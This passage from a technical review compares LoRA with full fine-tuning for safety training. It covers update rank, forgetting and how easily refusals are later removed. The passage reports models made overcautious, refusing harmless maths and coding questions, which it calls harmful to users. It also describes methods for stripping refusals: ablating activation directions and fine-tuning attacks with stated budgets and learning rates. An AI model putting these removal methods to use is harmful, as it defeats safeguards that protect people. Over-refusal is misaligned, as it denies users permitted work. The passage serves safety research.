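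Altaf also scrambled the word order within each Wikipedia document, which left the models little to learn except how common each word is. The resulting updates were the most concentrated of all, with stable ranks of 4.2% on Qwen and 0.9% on SmolLM2. He could not explain why, but the result means that a low stable rank is poor evidence that a model has learned something narrow and coherent.

Preference training gave a similar result. Starting from his instruction-tuned Qwen model, Altaf ran DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then ran it again after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of them. The first model chose the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs, while the second performed at chance. Yet their updates had stable ranks of 5.3% and 5.5% and were equal in size. The first model learned only a modest preference, though, and the two runs shared the unswapped half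 of the data, so stronger preference training might still change these measurements.

The data had more influence on which directions an update used. Altaf compared the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates, on a scale where 1 means they span the same space. On SmolLM2, two instruction runs with different random seeds and samples overlapped by 0.51, but an instruction run and a Wikipedia run overlapped by only 0.13. (Random directions would give 0.02.) None of the five rank measures reflects this difference, because they depend only on the singular values, not the singular vectors.

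### Thirteen released pairs

Small training runs may not resemble how companies train models, so Altaf also measured thirteen updates between released models with up to 8 billion weights. Seven were from a base model to its instruction-tuned version, three were from successive stages of training OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented model, and three were from specialist models for mathematics or code. By the threshold count, the updates used 91% to 99% of their directions, but their stable ranks were 1.6 to 27 times lower than those of noise. The updates for the specialist models fell within the range of those for the instruction-tuned models.

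The OLMo stages are harder to interpret. Supervised fine-tuning produced an update 9.8% as large as the original weights, while the DPO and reinforcement learning updates were each less than 0.5% as large. DPO left 39% of the stored weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 52% unchanged, and only 13% and 3% of the directions in their respective updates were stronger than rounding alone could produce. The very low stable ranks of these two updates are therefore weak evidence about preference training.

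Altaf also found that the main published version of the OLMo base model was not the parent of the instruction-tuned model. The cosine between their weights was zero. The difference between these unrelated models still had a stable rank 4.4 times lower than noise, close to that of the true update, so a low stable rank does not show that one model was fine-tuned from the other.

Altaf, the sole author, trained no model only on refusals, which remains the main limitation of this work for the dispute about safety. His controlled runs also used models with at most half a billion weights, and he ran DPO on only one of them. He is withholding the code while the paper is under review, so nobody else can yet repeat the analysis exactly.

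### A safety update that is both spread out and concentrated

Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured the weight update from refusal training. They applied full fine-tuning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion weights, and found that the update had a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers. They called these values high, which is true in comparison with a rank-1 adapter.

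Noise gives a different standard. The model's MLP matrices measure 5120 by 13,824, for which the formula above gives

$$\frac{5120 \times 13824}{(\sqrt{5120}+\sqrt{13824})^2} \approx 1980.$$

By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, the safety update's stable rank is 20 to 50 times lower than that of noise. The conclusion doesn't depend on the matrix's exact shape, because even a 1024 by 5120 matrix of noise would have a stable rank of about 490. The update uses many more directions than an adapter would, but it is far more concentrated than a random change.

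Refusal training may concentrate an update in fewer directions than general instruction training does, but these figures cannot establish that. In the MLP gate projection matrices, Altaf's instruction updates had stable ranks about 8 times lower than noise on Qwen and 18 times lower on SmolLM2. If the choice of model alone can more than double the ratio, comparing the two kinds of training requires using the same model and the same amount of training.

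In the cancellation argument, a stable rank of 40 to 100 means that an attacker's rank-8 adapter could cancel at most 8% to 20% of the update's squared size. But rank-1 adapters taught refusal about as well, so most of the full update evidently isn't needed to produce refusals, and an attacker may not need to cancel that part.

### Size and overlap in LoRA and full updates

Fewer studies directly compare safety training with full fine-tuning and with LoRA. Mou and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama chat models on the same refusals with each method and found that the LoRA updates were larger in most layers. This surprised them, because LoRA had done less harm to the models' general abilities. But they used a learning rate of 0.00001 for LoRA and 0.000001 for full fine-tuning, which may partly explain the difference in size.

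They attribute the milder side effects to LoRA putting safety in directions at right angles to the ones the model already uses. For each matrix, they calculated the cosine between every pair of the update's eight strongest input directions and the original weights' eight strongest, and kept the largest. In the five matrices with the most overlap, the largest cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

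Chance alone would produce the LoRA figure. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.017 in the 3,584 dimensions of the Qwen model. The largest of 64 such cosines would be about 0.04, and the largest across the model's roughly 200 matrices would be about 0.07. Mou and colleagues therefore found no special relation between LoRA's directions and the strongest original ones, but this doesn't mean that training put safety in a separate set of directions.

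LoRA's random initialization may be enough to explain the result. The input directions of the product $BA$ are combinations of the rows of $A$, which start out random. If training changes $A$ only a little, the directions stay nearly random whatever the data. Mou and colleagues found more overlap for adapters trained on finance and code than for safety adapters. This could mean that safety is more separate from the model's other abilities, or that the finance and code data moved $A$ further from its starting point.

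A square weight matrix with no zero singular values responds to every nonzero input, so no update can be orthogonal to everything the matrix does. This is true even of an update that uses only eight of 3,584 directions.

Chance cannot explain the overlap above 0.4. Full fine-tuning seems to change how the model responds to the inputs it already amplifies most. But rounding may have contributed to the overlap. When Mou and colleagues examined more directions than a LoRA adapter had, the overlap rose sharply, even though the extra directions contained almost none of the update. Rounding errors are larger where the weights are larger, so they might resemble the strong directions in the original weights. If so, rounding could also have raised the overlap for full fine-tuning, where the learning rate was small.

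### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can leave a more distinctive mark on the finished matrix. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared singular vectors before and after training on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, code and text classification. They call a singular vector $y$ of the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i \cos(y, x_i) < \epsilon,$$

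where the $x_i$ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and $\epsilon$ is a chosen threshold. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a vector can be a mixture of all the original ones and still resemble none of them. Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, they found intruders after LoRA training of Llama-2-7B at ranks up to 256, and almost none after full fine-tuning. A rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics had none either.

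To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, they changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma\,u v^{\top}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the intruder's singular value, and $u$ and $v$ are its output and input directions. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 deletes the intruder. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, $\lambda = 0.3$ removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on pre-training text, and reduced accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Weakening an original singular vector of similar strength made the forgetting worse. This comparison is good causal evidence because it rules out the possibility that weakening any strong direction would have helped.

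Shuttleworth and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a small text-classification model, on six tasks in turn, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. Every task added intruders, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning in every round. The lowest-rank adapters did worst.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, worked out how strong an update must be before an intruder appears. A weak update in a new direction blends into the existing singular vectors, while a strong one stands out as a vector of its own. For an update in a random direction, the critical strength depends only on the singular values of the original matrix:

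$$\bar\theta = D(z_0)^{-1/2}, \qquad D(z) = \varphi(z)\left[c\,\varphi(z) + \frac{1-c}{z}\right], \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \frac{z}{z^2-\sigma_i^2}.$$

In this formula, $p$ is the number of singular values, $c$ is the matrix's shorter side divided by its longer side, and $z_0$ is a point just above the largest singular value. When many singular values are close to the largest, $\varphi$ is large and a weaker update is enough to produce an intruder. Dividing the threshold $\bar\theta$ by the largest singular value of the adapter's scaled product gives the factor by which the adapter must be strengthened to produce an intruder. For example, if the threshold is 10 and the adapter's largest singular value is 5, an intruder should appear when the adapter is twice as strong.

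Across 18 adapters and 9,840 scans of individual matrices, the prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold 82% of the time. But giving every matrix the median threshold of its own adapter did just as well, at 83%, although calculating that median requires running the scans first. The formula was more successful at identifying which matrices already contained intruders. Given a random pair of matrices, one with intruders and one without, it ranked them correctly 89% of the time on average. Real intruders tended to appear at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted.

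The theory also suggests that full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its update over many directions. In Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the full updates had participation ratios of about 385 and 345, and their strongest new components reached less than 1% of the critical strength. Rank therefore matters because it affects how concentrated an update is. When Xie and Alanwar spread an artificial update of fixed size over 16 directions, intruders appeared at about three times the strength needed for a single direction. The learning rate also matters. Halving it for a rank-256 adapter on a Mistral model reduced the share of matrices with intruders from 91% to 27%.

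None of these experiments measured refusals. Xie and Alanwar trained models mostly on mathematics and general instructions, and both studies measured forgetting using ordinary text prediction and general benchmarks.

The implications for safety are unclear. The six-task experiment suggests that safety installed with LoRA might erode faster under further LoRA training. But Shuttleworth and colleagues used the same method in every round, so the loss could have come from how the model first learned a task or from how it learned the later ones. The scaling experiment is more reassuring, because weakening an intruder barely affected the mathematical skill that the adapter had taught. If refusals behaved the same way, an attacker could not remove them just by shrinking the most conspicuous direction.

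### Looking for safety in the finished model

Earlier work looked for safety in the finished weights instead of the update. Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, removed selected neurons and low-rank components from safety-trained models to find which parts refusals depended on. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite this work as evidence that the weights critical to safety lie in a low-rank subspace, and partly for that reason they used LoRA. But the finding is about which parts of the finished weights are necessary for refusal, and the update that trained the model to refuse could still have had any rank.

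Other researchers measure activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes a prompt. A full-rank weight update can produce a low-rank change in activations if the prompts resemble one another, because similar prompts use only some of the weight matrix's input directions. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared three released chat models with their base versions on 200 harmful requests. It collected the differences in activations into a matrix and counted the directions needed to account for 95% of that matrix's squared size.

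Researchers normally compare a chat model given a specially formatted prompt with a base model given plain text, so the difference between them includes the effect of the formatting. Using the same format for both reduced the measured rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, to 12 for Llama, 17 for Gemma and 16 for Qwen, out of at least 3,584 possible directions.

Nakamura also measured contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French and questions against statements. On Llama and Gemma, these had a rank of between 30 and 40 directions, which is 1.9 to 2.7 times the rank of the safety shift. Safety was somewhat more concentrated, but a low rank seems to be common for any concept that a model represents along fixed directions. Much of the safety shift was also a single average displacement that all the harmful requests shared. After Nakamura subtracted it, the rank of the safety shift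 rose to between 76 and 80.

### Equal rank, unequal fragility

Nakamura's models also show that rank can be a poor predictor of fragility. He removed the strongest directions of the shift from the activations in a band of middle layers and counted how many of 100 new harmful requests each model refused. Removing the top three directions reduced Gemma's refusal rate from 99% to zero, Qwen's from 96% to 54%, and Llama's from 97% to 80%. Removing three random directions left all three models at 94% or higher. Llama kept the most refusals despite having the lowest rank, while Gemma had the highest rank and kept none. In Llama, removing only the second-strongest direction had almost no effect, so a direction's strength did not reliably indicate its importance either.

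Nakamura tested the link more directly in a toy network with 128 hidden units, which he trained to give a fixed safe answer in one region of its inputs. He added a training penalty to raise the rank, and two versions reached about 40% of full rank. One still gave the safe answer every time after he removed 80 directions, but the other did so only 10% of the time after he removed 40. The network trained without the penalty had a rank of about 17% and gave the safe answer 26% of the time after losing 40 directions. Spreading out the change therefore helped up to a point, which gives the causal interpretation some support. However, Nakamura's attack edits activations while the model runs, and he does not claim that the results extend to fine-tuning attacks.

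Altaf provides the clearest example of what a rank number leaves out. He took the real post-training update of Qwen3-0.6B and replaced its directions with random ones, keeping every singular value the same. All five rank measures and the update size were therefore unchanged. With the random directions, the base model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to 5.8%. The real update produced a working chat model that scored 64.5% in its own chat format. (The difference in prompts exaggerates the contrast. With the base model's prompt, the real update scored 19.9%, partly because many answers ran out of space. Among finished answers, 42% were right with the real update and 7% to 8% with random ones.)

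If two updates with identical singular values can have such different effects, singular values alone cannot determine how easily refusals disappear. They limit how much of an update a low-rank attack can subtract, and they can show whether one training method concentrates its changes more than another. The number of training steps needed to remove refusals also depends on which directions the model uses for refusal, and on whether other directions can produce refusals when those fail. None of these studies measured the rank of a safety update and then counted the steps of further training needed to remove the refusals.

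## Training comparisons: what full fine-tuning and LoRA make a model forget

Researchers can also compare full fine-tuning and LoRA by training the same model with each and testing what it can still do. Most have done this to find out which earlier abilities a model loses as it learns something new. They vary the method used to install the new behaviour, but usually don't attack that behaviour afterwards. The first careful comparisons used ordinary tasks, and the problems found in them also affect the safety experiments.

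### Code and mathematics

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, on code and, separately, on mathematics. For each subject, one set of runs used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and another used an instruction dataset of 73 million tokens for code or 103 million for mathematics. They tested LoRA adapters of rank 16, 64 and 256 on all the attention and MLP matrices, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured learning with programming problems or school mathematics problems, and forgetting with the average score on three tests of common sense and elementary science.

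After instruction tuning on code, that average was 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 with a rank-64 adapter. But the rank-64 model had also learned less, solving 41.7% of the programming problems after four epochs, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning at its best. As Biderman and colleagues remark, a model that changes less will trivially forget less, so the informative comparison is between models that have learned equally well. A rank-256 adapter matched full fine-tuning on code, solving 49.8% of the problems, and still forgot less.

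In mathematics, by contrast, the two methods forgot about the same amount. After 16 epochs of instruction tuning, the rank-256 LoRA model scored 0.567 on the forgetting tests and the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.559. At equal mathematical skill, full fine-tuning if anything forgot less. Higher LoRA ranks generally learned more and forgot more, so Biderman and colleagues describe rank as a knob for trading off learning against forgetting.

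### Learning rate and forgetting

Their search kept the learning rate that taught the new task best. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) also finds that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning when the rate is chosen this way. But full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less, and when the rate could vary, there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. The trade-off curves come from GPT-2, a small and old model. Both methods used the optimizer from its pre-training, which the paper presents as a way to reduce forgetting, so the result may be weaker where developers switch optimizers.

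Two other studies also found little difference. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model learned to answer 168 questions it had previously got wrong on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, both with full fine-tuning and with a rank-16 LoRA adapter. It forgot 188 answers it had previously got right with full fine-tuning, and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it forgot slightly more with LoRA (286) than with full fine-tuning (264). *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports comparable forgetting with the two methods, and suggests that models that can already translate need to change less when trained on translation than when trained on code or mathematics.

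LoRA sometimes keeps its advantage, though. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to classify satellite photographs. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy and retained 41.2% of the model's earlier accuracy on everyday images. LoRA reached 95.2% and retained 86.4%. Retention under full fine-tuning ranged from 3.7% at the highest of four learning rates to 55.0% at the lowest, which was still well below LoRA's.

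The choice of learning rate can also change whether LoRA or full fine-tuning appears to learn better. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) covers classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe, a different skill from refusing. With learning rates selected on validation data, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. With the earlier rates, full fine-tuning had led by about two points (calculated by subtraction).

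### Matching what the two methods learn

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning if the adapters cover all layers, especially the MLP matrices that hold most of the weights, and have enough parameters to store the information in the training data. In some settings, however, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, regardless of LoRA's rank. The experiments covered ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with the learning rate tuned separately for each condition.

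Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a ratio of 9.8, and preliminary evidence suggested 15 for runs shorter than about 100 steps. A comparison that uses the same rate for both methods is therefore likely to make LoRA learn too slowly, or to make full fine-tuning take larger steps than it needs and forget more. The experiments measured only learning, so we don't know whether the two methods forget equally when each uses its best rate.

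The best learning rate hardly depended on rank, which partly resolves the concern that the factor $\alpha/r$ distorts comparisons between ranks. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 pieces that all start from the same random distribution, so the first training step changes each piece by the same expected amount. Dividing the sum by $r$ gives an average that doesn't depend on $r$, so adapters of different rank learn at the same speed at the start of training.

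The condition about storage helps explain why a model can learn refusal through a rank-1 adapter. Thinking Machines Lab cites an estimate that networks store about 2 bits per parameter, and puts typical training text at around 1 bit per token. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has 3 million parameters, so it can store about 6 million bits. If each refusal is 100 tokens long, 4,000 refusals contain at most about 400,000 bits. By this rough arithmetic, even the smallest adapter has 15 times the capacity it needs.

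As with refusal, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning when models learned mathematics by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and receives a reward if it succeeds. Each attempt provides about one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide only about 320,000 bits. Few people would conclude from this result that mathematical reasoning is a rank-1 ability. Likewise, the success of a rank-1 adapter in safety training shows that the training required little new information, not that safety itself has a low-rank structure.

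### Distance from the original model

If rank and learning rate both influence forgetting, something that they both affect may predict it better. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose the distance between the answers of the old and new models on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_0(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $p_0$ is the model before training and $p$ is the model after it. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is large when the trained model assigns low probability to answers the original model would have given.

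They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, not LoRA with full fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using dozens of settings. They also trained a small image network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured what it forgot about pictures of clothing. A quadratic function of the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variance in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language model. Three measures of how far the small network's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

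Rank could not predict forgetting in this experiment because every update had full rank, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test stable rank. The better evidence that KL divergence predicts forgetting comes from changing the training labels. For the digit task, they calculated the fully correct labels closest to the original model's answers. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

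Their account of why reinforcement learning forgets less suggests that training on refusals in one fixed wording may cause forgetting that has nothing to do with safety. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 to two acceptable refusals and 0.6 to complying. If it learns only from its own acceptable answers, the probabilities of the two refusals rise to 0.25 and 0.75. If it trains on a dataset that always uses the first refusal, they move to 1 and 0. The model now refuses every time in both cases, but its divergence from the original model is 0.92 in the first and 2.30 in the second. This calculation follows their theorem, which takes the divergence in the opposite direction from the formula above. That version predicted forgetting in the small network almost as well, at 93%.

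Firmer refusals also increase the distance. Raising the probability of refusing from 0.01 to 0.99 gives a divergence of about 4.5 by the formula above. Raising it to 0.9999 instead gives about 9.1, although users would hardly notice the difference. If forgetting follows KL divergence, a fair comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning requires models that refuse equally firmly.

### Refusal training on reasoning models

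Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three models to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek had already trained all three for step-by-step reasoning, two of them Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights and the third a Llama model with 8 billion. Each training example paired a harmful request with the same short thought, that the model should not answer, followed by a refusal. They measured safety mainly on the 310 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, using another model as the judge. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two sets of programming problems.

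Researchers tested a checkpoint after every epoch, for five epochs of full fine-tuning and ten of LoRA. On all three models, rank-1 adapters on the MLP matrices reached about the same safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning performance close to its original level. The remaining losses were small, such as those of the 14-billion-parameter model on programming and the Llama model on competition mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model sometimes improved.

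Further runs on the 14-billion-parameter model tested how small the adapter could be. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and competition mathematics, and nearly the best between safety and science questions. Adding adapters to the attention matrices made little difference. Each MLP block has three matrices (gate, up and down). Training only the up matrix did about as well as training all three, or better on programming, while training only the down matrix did noticeably worse. When the adapter was restricted to 16 of the 48 layers, layers 17 to 32 gave better results than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. Half of layers 17 to 32 are also in the 25-to-40 group, so the experiment locates the useful layers only roughly.

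The full fine-tuning and LoRA runs differed in more than rank. All runs used a learning rate of 0.00005, although the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. The shared rate may have been too high for full fine-tuning and inflated its losses. On the two smaller models, LoRA trained for twice as many epochs with batches half the size, which makes four times as many steps if neither run accumulated gradients over several batches. On the 14-billion-parameter model, LoRA trained for twice as many steps. Longer training normally causes more forgetting, so this difference makes LoRA's result more impressive.

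Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether LoRA's advantage comes from its update avoiding the directions on which reasoning depends. They removed the part of each rank-4 adapter's update that overlapped with the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. This reduced safety, so they had to enlarge the rest of the update to compensate. The best resulting model outperformed ordinary LoRA in mathematics and science, but in programming it scored slightly higher on one benchmark and slightly lower on the other. They also penalized overlap during training, but changing the strength of the penalty made no significant difference. If avoiding those directions were the main reason for LoRA's advantage, reducing the overlap further should have helped more consistently.

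### Refusals and preferences in chat models

Mou and colleagues took instruction-tuned chat models that already had some safety training and added more, using either supervised training on refusals or DPO on preference pairs. They repeated each full fine-tuning run with 12,000 general examples mixed in, but used only safety data for the LoRA runs. In the table, attack success is the percentage of unsafe replies to prompts from WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests. These attacks change only the prompt, not the model's weights.

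| Safety training | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Mistral-7B: attack success | Mistral-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 40.05 | 70.43 | 18.30 | 54.48 | 56.70 | 56.81 |
| Refusals, full | 0.05 | 67.22 | 0.05 | 9.34 | 0.00 | 6.25 |
| Refusals and general data, full | 16.25 | 68.84 | 15.30 | 63.41 | 29.35 | 55.50 |
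| Refusals, LoRA | 7.80 | 69.47 | 0.45 | 53.49 | 7.15 | 53.36 |
| Preferences, full | 15.95 | 69.98 | 6.45 | 11.83 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Preferences and general data, full | 29.95 | 70.50 | 21.15 | 54.98 | 37.20 | 53.04 |
| Preferences, LoRA | 29.40 | 70.20 | 11.15 | 54.40 | 40.00 | 55.12 |

Full fine-tuning on refusals almost eliminated successful jailbreaks but considerably weakened other abilities. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the Qwen model's score fell from 71.2 to 60.4 with full fine-tuning, but only to 70.2 with LoRA. The Llama model's score fell from 45.8 to 32.6 with full fine-tuning and to 45.6 with LoRA. Similarly, the score of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights fell from 74.8 to 59.4 with full fine-tuning and to 71.0 with LoRA, while attack success fell from 29.55% to 0.10% with full fine-tuning and to 6.10% with LoRA.

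LoRA also usually left the models less safe, most clearly after preference training. On Qwen, preference training reduced attack success only to 29.40% with LoRA, compared with 15.95% with full fine-tuning, so LoRA's better MATH-500 score (71.6 against 66.4) may reflect weaker safety training. Weaker safety training does not explain all of LoRA's advantage, however. The Qwen model trained on refusals with LoRA was both safer than the fully fine-tuned preference model (7.80% attack success against 15.95%) and better on MATH-500 (70.2 against 66.4), though these two models differ in training objective as well as method. The two Llama models trained on refusals were the closest in safety, with attack success rates of 0.45% and 0.05%, and the LoRA model forgot far less.

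Learning rates are less of a problem here than in the reasoning experiments. Mou and colleagues found that high rates made full fine-tuning forget and low rates made LoRA slow to learn, so they used a rate ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, in line with the ratio that Thinking Machines Lab reported. But they used only one rate for each method, so the results don't trace a full trade-off curve. They also didn't train LoRA with general data, so the effect of the data mixture on LoRA is unknown.

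Their findings on rank are hard to reconcile with those of Xue and Mirzasoleiman. Very high ranks weakened the gain in safety, while very low ranks did somewhat more damage to general ability. The best rank for the 14-billion-parameter model was 16. A rank of 1 may be enough to learn one fixed style of refusal but not quite enough to learn varied replies to 15 kinds of jailbreak, though nobody has tested the two datasets on the same model.

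### Lost abilities and excessive refusals

Much of the drop in MMLU scores probably reflects refusals rather than lost knowledge. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25, but the fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models scored 9.34 and 6.25. An answer counted as correct only if it began with the right option, so refusals were always marked wrong. When Mou and colleagues read the replies, they found that these models often refused harmless requests.

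Other scores support this explanation. The same Llama model's programming score fell only from 68.63 to 66.28, which would be odd if training had erased most of what it knew. When the training data included general examples, the model's MMLU score rose to 63.41, nine points above its starting score. That gain more likely came from learning to answer in the expected format than from learning that much history and law.

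Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran into the same problem with programming tests. The standard test software starts each reply with a sentence announcing a Python solution. They removed that sentence because it effectively forced their fully fine-tuned models to write code when the models would otherwise often have refused. They suspect the sentence explains why an earlier study found such models good at programming. The models had evidently kept some programming ability even though they often refused to write code.

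Excessive refusal still harms users, but it has different implications for robustness than forgetting does. A model that refuses to do mathematics has learned refusal too broadly rather than lost the ability, and its refusals might even take longer to remove. The "safety tax" in these studies combines forgetting and excessive refusal, and the scores don't show how much each contributes. Starting the model's reply for it, as the programming software did, would help separate them.

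### Two results for instruction-tuned models

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found that LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without special training in reasoning. They explain this with their regression theory, in which spare LoRA rank does less damage to abilities that use many directions. They suggest that instruction following uses fewer directions than reasoning does. But Mou and colleagues did find LoRA's advantage on four instruction-tuned models.

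The results may disagree because the two groups tested different abilities. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested the small model on three short language tasks: choosing a cause or effect, reading a passage, and judging whether one statement follows from another. Mou and colleagues tested mathematics, programming, broad knowledge and conversation. Under the theory, LoRA could preserve a chat model's more complex abilities, such as mathematics, while harming simpler ones. This explanation is plausible, but neither group measured how many directions any of these abilities uses.

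There are also several simpler explanations. LoRA lost its advantage on a model with 1.5 billion weights, while the other four models had 7 to 14 billion. The refusal data differed, with one fixed thought in one study and varied replies by GPT-4 in the other. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate five times higher than Mou and colleagues did for LoRA, and 50 times higher for full fine-tuning. Because the studies differ in so many ways and LoRA lost its advantage on only one small model, the result is weak evidence about instruction-tuned models in general. Training the 1.5-billion-weight model with Mou and colleagues' data and learning rates, and testing it on both sets of tasks, would show which differences matter.

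### Why less forgetting need not make safety last

These studies measure the abilities a model loses during safety training and how safely it behaves immediately afterwards. Neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues report testing a model against a later fine-tuning attack, in their main experiments or their appendices.

The closest thing to a comparison of forgetting under the two methods is an experiment in which Mou and colleagues added safety training in three rounds, each covering new kinds of jailbreak. With LoRA, attack success on Qwen fell from 40.05% to 32.55%, then 21.70%, then 14.55%. The later rounds evidently did not undo the earlier ones, but their data also taught safety. Benign fine-tuning would not have pushed the model to keep refusing, and a fine-tuning attack would have pushed it to comply. The experiment also compared LoRA training on refusals with full fine-tuning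 on preferences, so any difference could come from the method or the objective.

A training method that makes a model forget less does not necessarily produce safety that lasts. A developer can use LoRA during safety training to preserve older abilities such as mathematics, which survive if the safety update disturbs them little. Whether the new refusals survive a later attack depends on how much they are disturbed by a different update, which the attacker chooses.

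Leaving the original model mostly intact could even make safety easier to remove, if the small change also produced weaker refusals. Consider an attack that trains the model to comply, and suppose that each step lowers the log-odds of refusing by 0.1 times the current probability of refusing. The gradient of the usual training loss behaves roughly like this. The number of steps needed to bring the probability of refusing down to one half is then about

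$$10\left(z + 1 - e^{-z}\right),$$

where $z$ is the log-odds of refusing at the start. The attack success rates on Qwen after refusal training were 0.05% with full fine-tuning and 7.80% with LoRA. If those figures were the probabilities of complying with each request, $z$ would be 7.60 and 2.47, and the attack would take about 86 steps and 34 steps.

This calculation is only an illustration, because a 7.80% success rate probably means that some requests nearly always succeed and most nearly always fail, and because training changes weights that many requests share. But it shows how full fine-tuning could appear to make safety more robust for a reason unrelated to rank. If the developer trained the LoRA model until it refused as firmly as the fully fine-tuned model, the same formula would give 86 steps for both.

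Experiments with several rounds of ordinary training also conflict on which method forgets less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that BERT, a small language model, forgot 19.9% on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA as it learned a sequence of text tasks. But the LoRA models finished with lower average accuracy, 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so they must have learned the tasks less well to begin with. In the six-task experiment by Shuttleworth and colleagues, LoRA forgot faster. Both experiments used one method throughout each sequence, so neither can show whether the method used first affects how long a behaviour lasts.

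## Attack experiments: how much further training removes safety

The researchers in the previous section varied how they trained safety into a model, but did not then try to remove it. In most attack experiments, researchers start with a finished chat model, usually one that a company has released, so they do not vary its safety training. They train the model further and measure how many harmful requests it then fulfils. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers first trained the safety into the model themselves, with LoRA.

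### From a budget to a number of steps

Papers usually describe an attack by its budget, meaning the number of training examples, the number of passes through them (epochs) and the number of examples in each batch. At every step the optimizer averages the gradient over one batch and changes the weights once, so

$$\text{steps} = \frac{\text{examples} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}.$$

An attack with 100 examples, 10 epochs and batches of 10 takes 100 steps.

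Step counts are comparable only at the same learning rate. Most of these experiments use a version of the Adam optimizer, which moves each trained weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. In 100 steps, a weight can move by at most about 0.005 at a learning rate of 0.00005, and 20 times as far at a rate of 0.001.

In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two released chat models on the same 100 harmful examples, using rank-8 adapters and batches of five for five epochs, or 100 steps. Llama-2-7B-Chat lost nearly all its refusals at a learning rate of 0.00005. Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept too many of its refusals at that rate, so they raised it to 0.001. Judged by steps alone, the two models look equally fragile, but Llama-3 needed a learning rate 20 times higher even though it was slightly less safe to begin with.

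LoRA and full fine-tuning aren't comparable at the same learning rate. In full fine-tuning, the rate controls how far the entries of $W$ move, whereas in LoRA it controls how far $A$ and $B$ move, and the weights change only through their product. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA is usually about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning, so a LoRA attack that uses the best rate for full fine-tuning may work more slowly than it could.

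How much safety an attack removes also depends on the mix of training data. When Hsu and colleagues added 1,000 ordinary dialogue-summarization examples, the attack on Llama-2 grew from 100 steps to 1,100. The model still saw each harmful example five times, but the attack success rate was 45.45% instead of 95.76%.

### Released chat models

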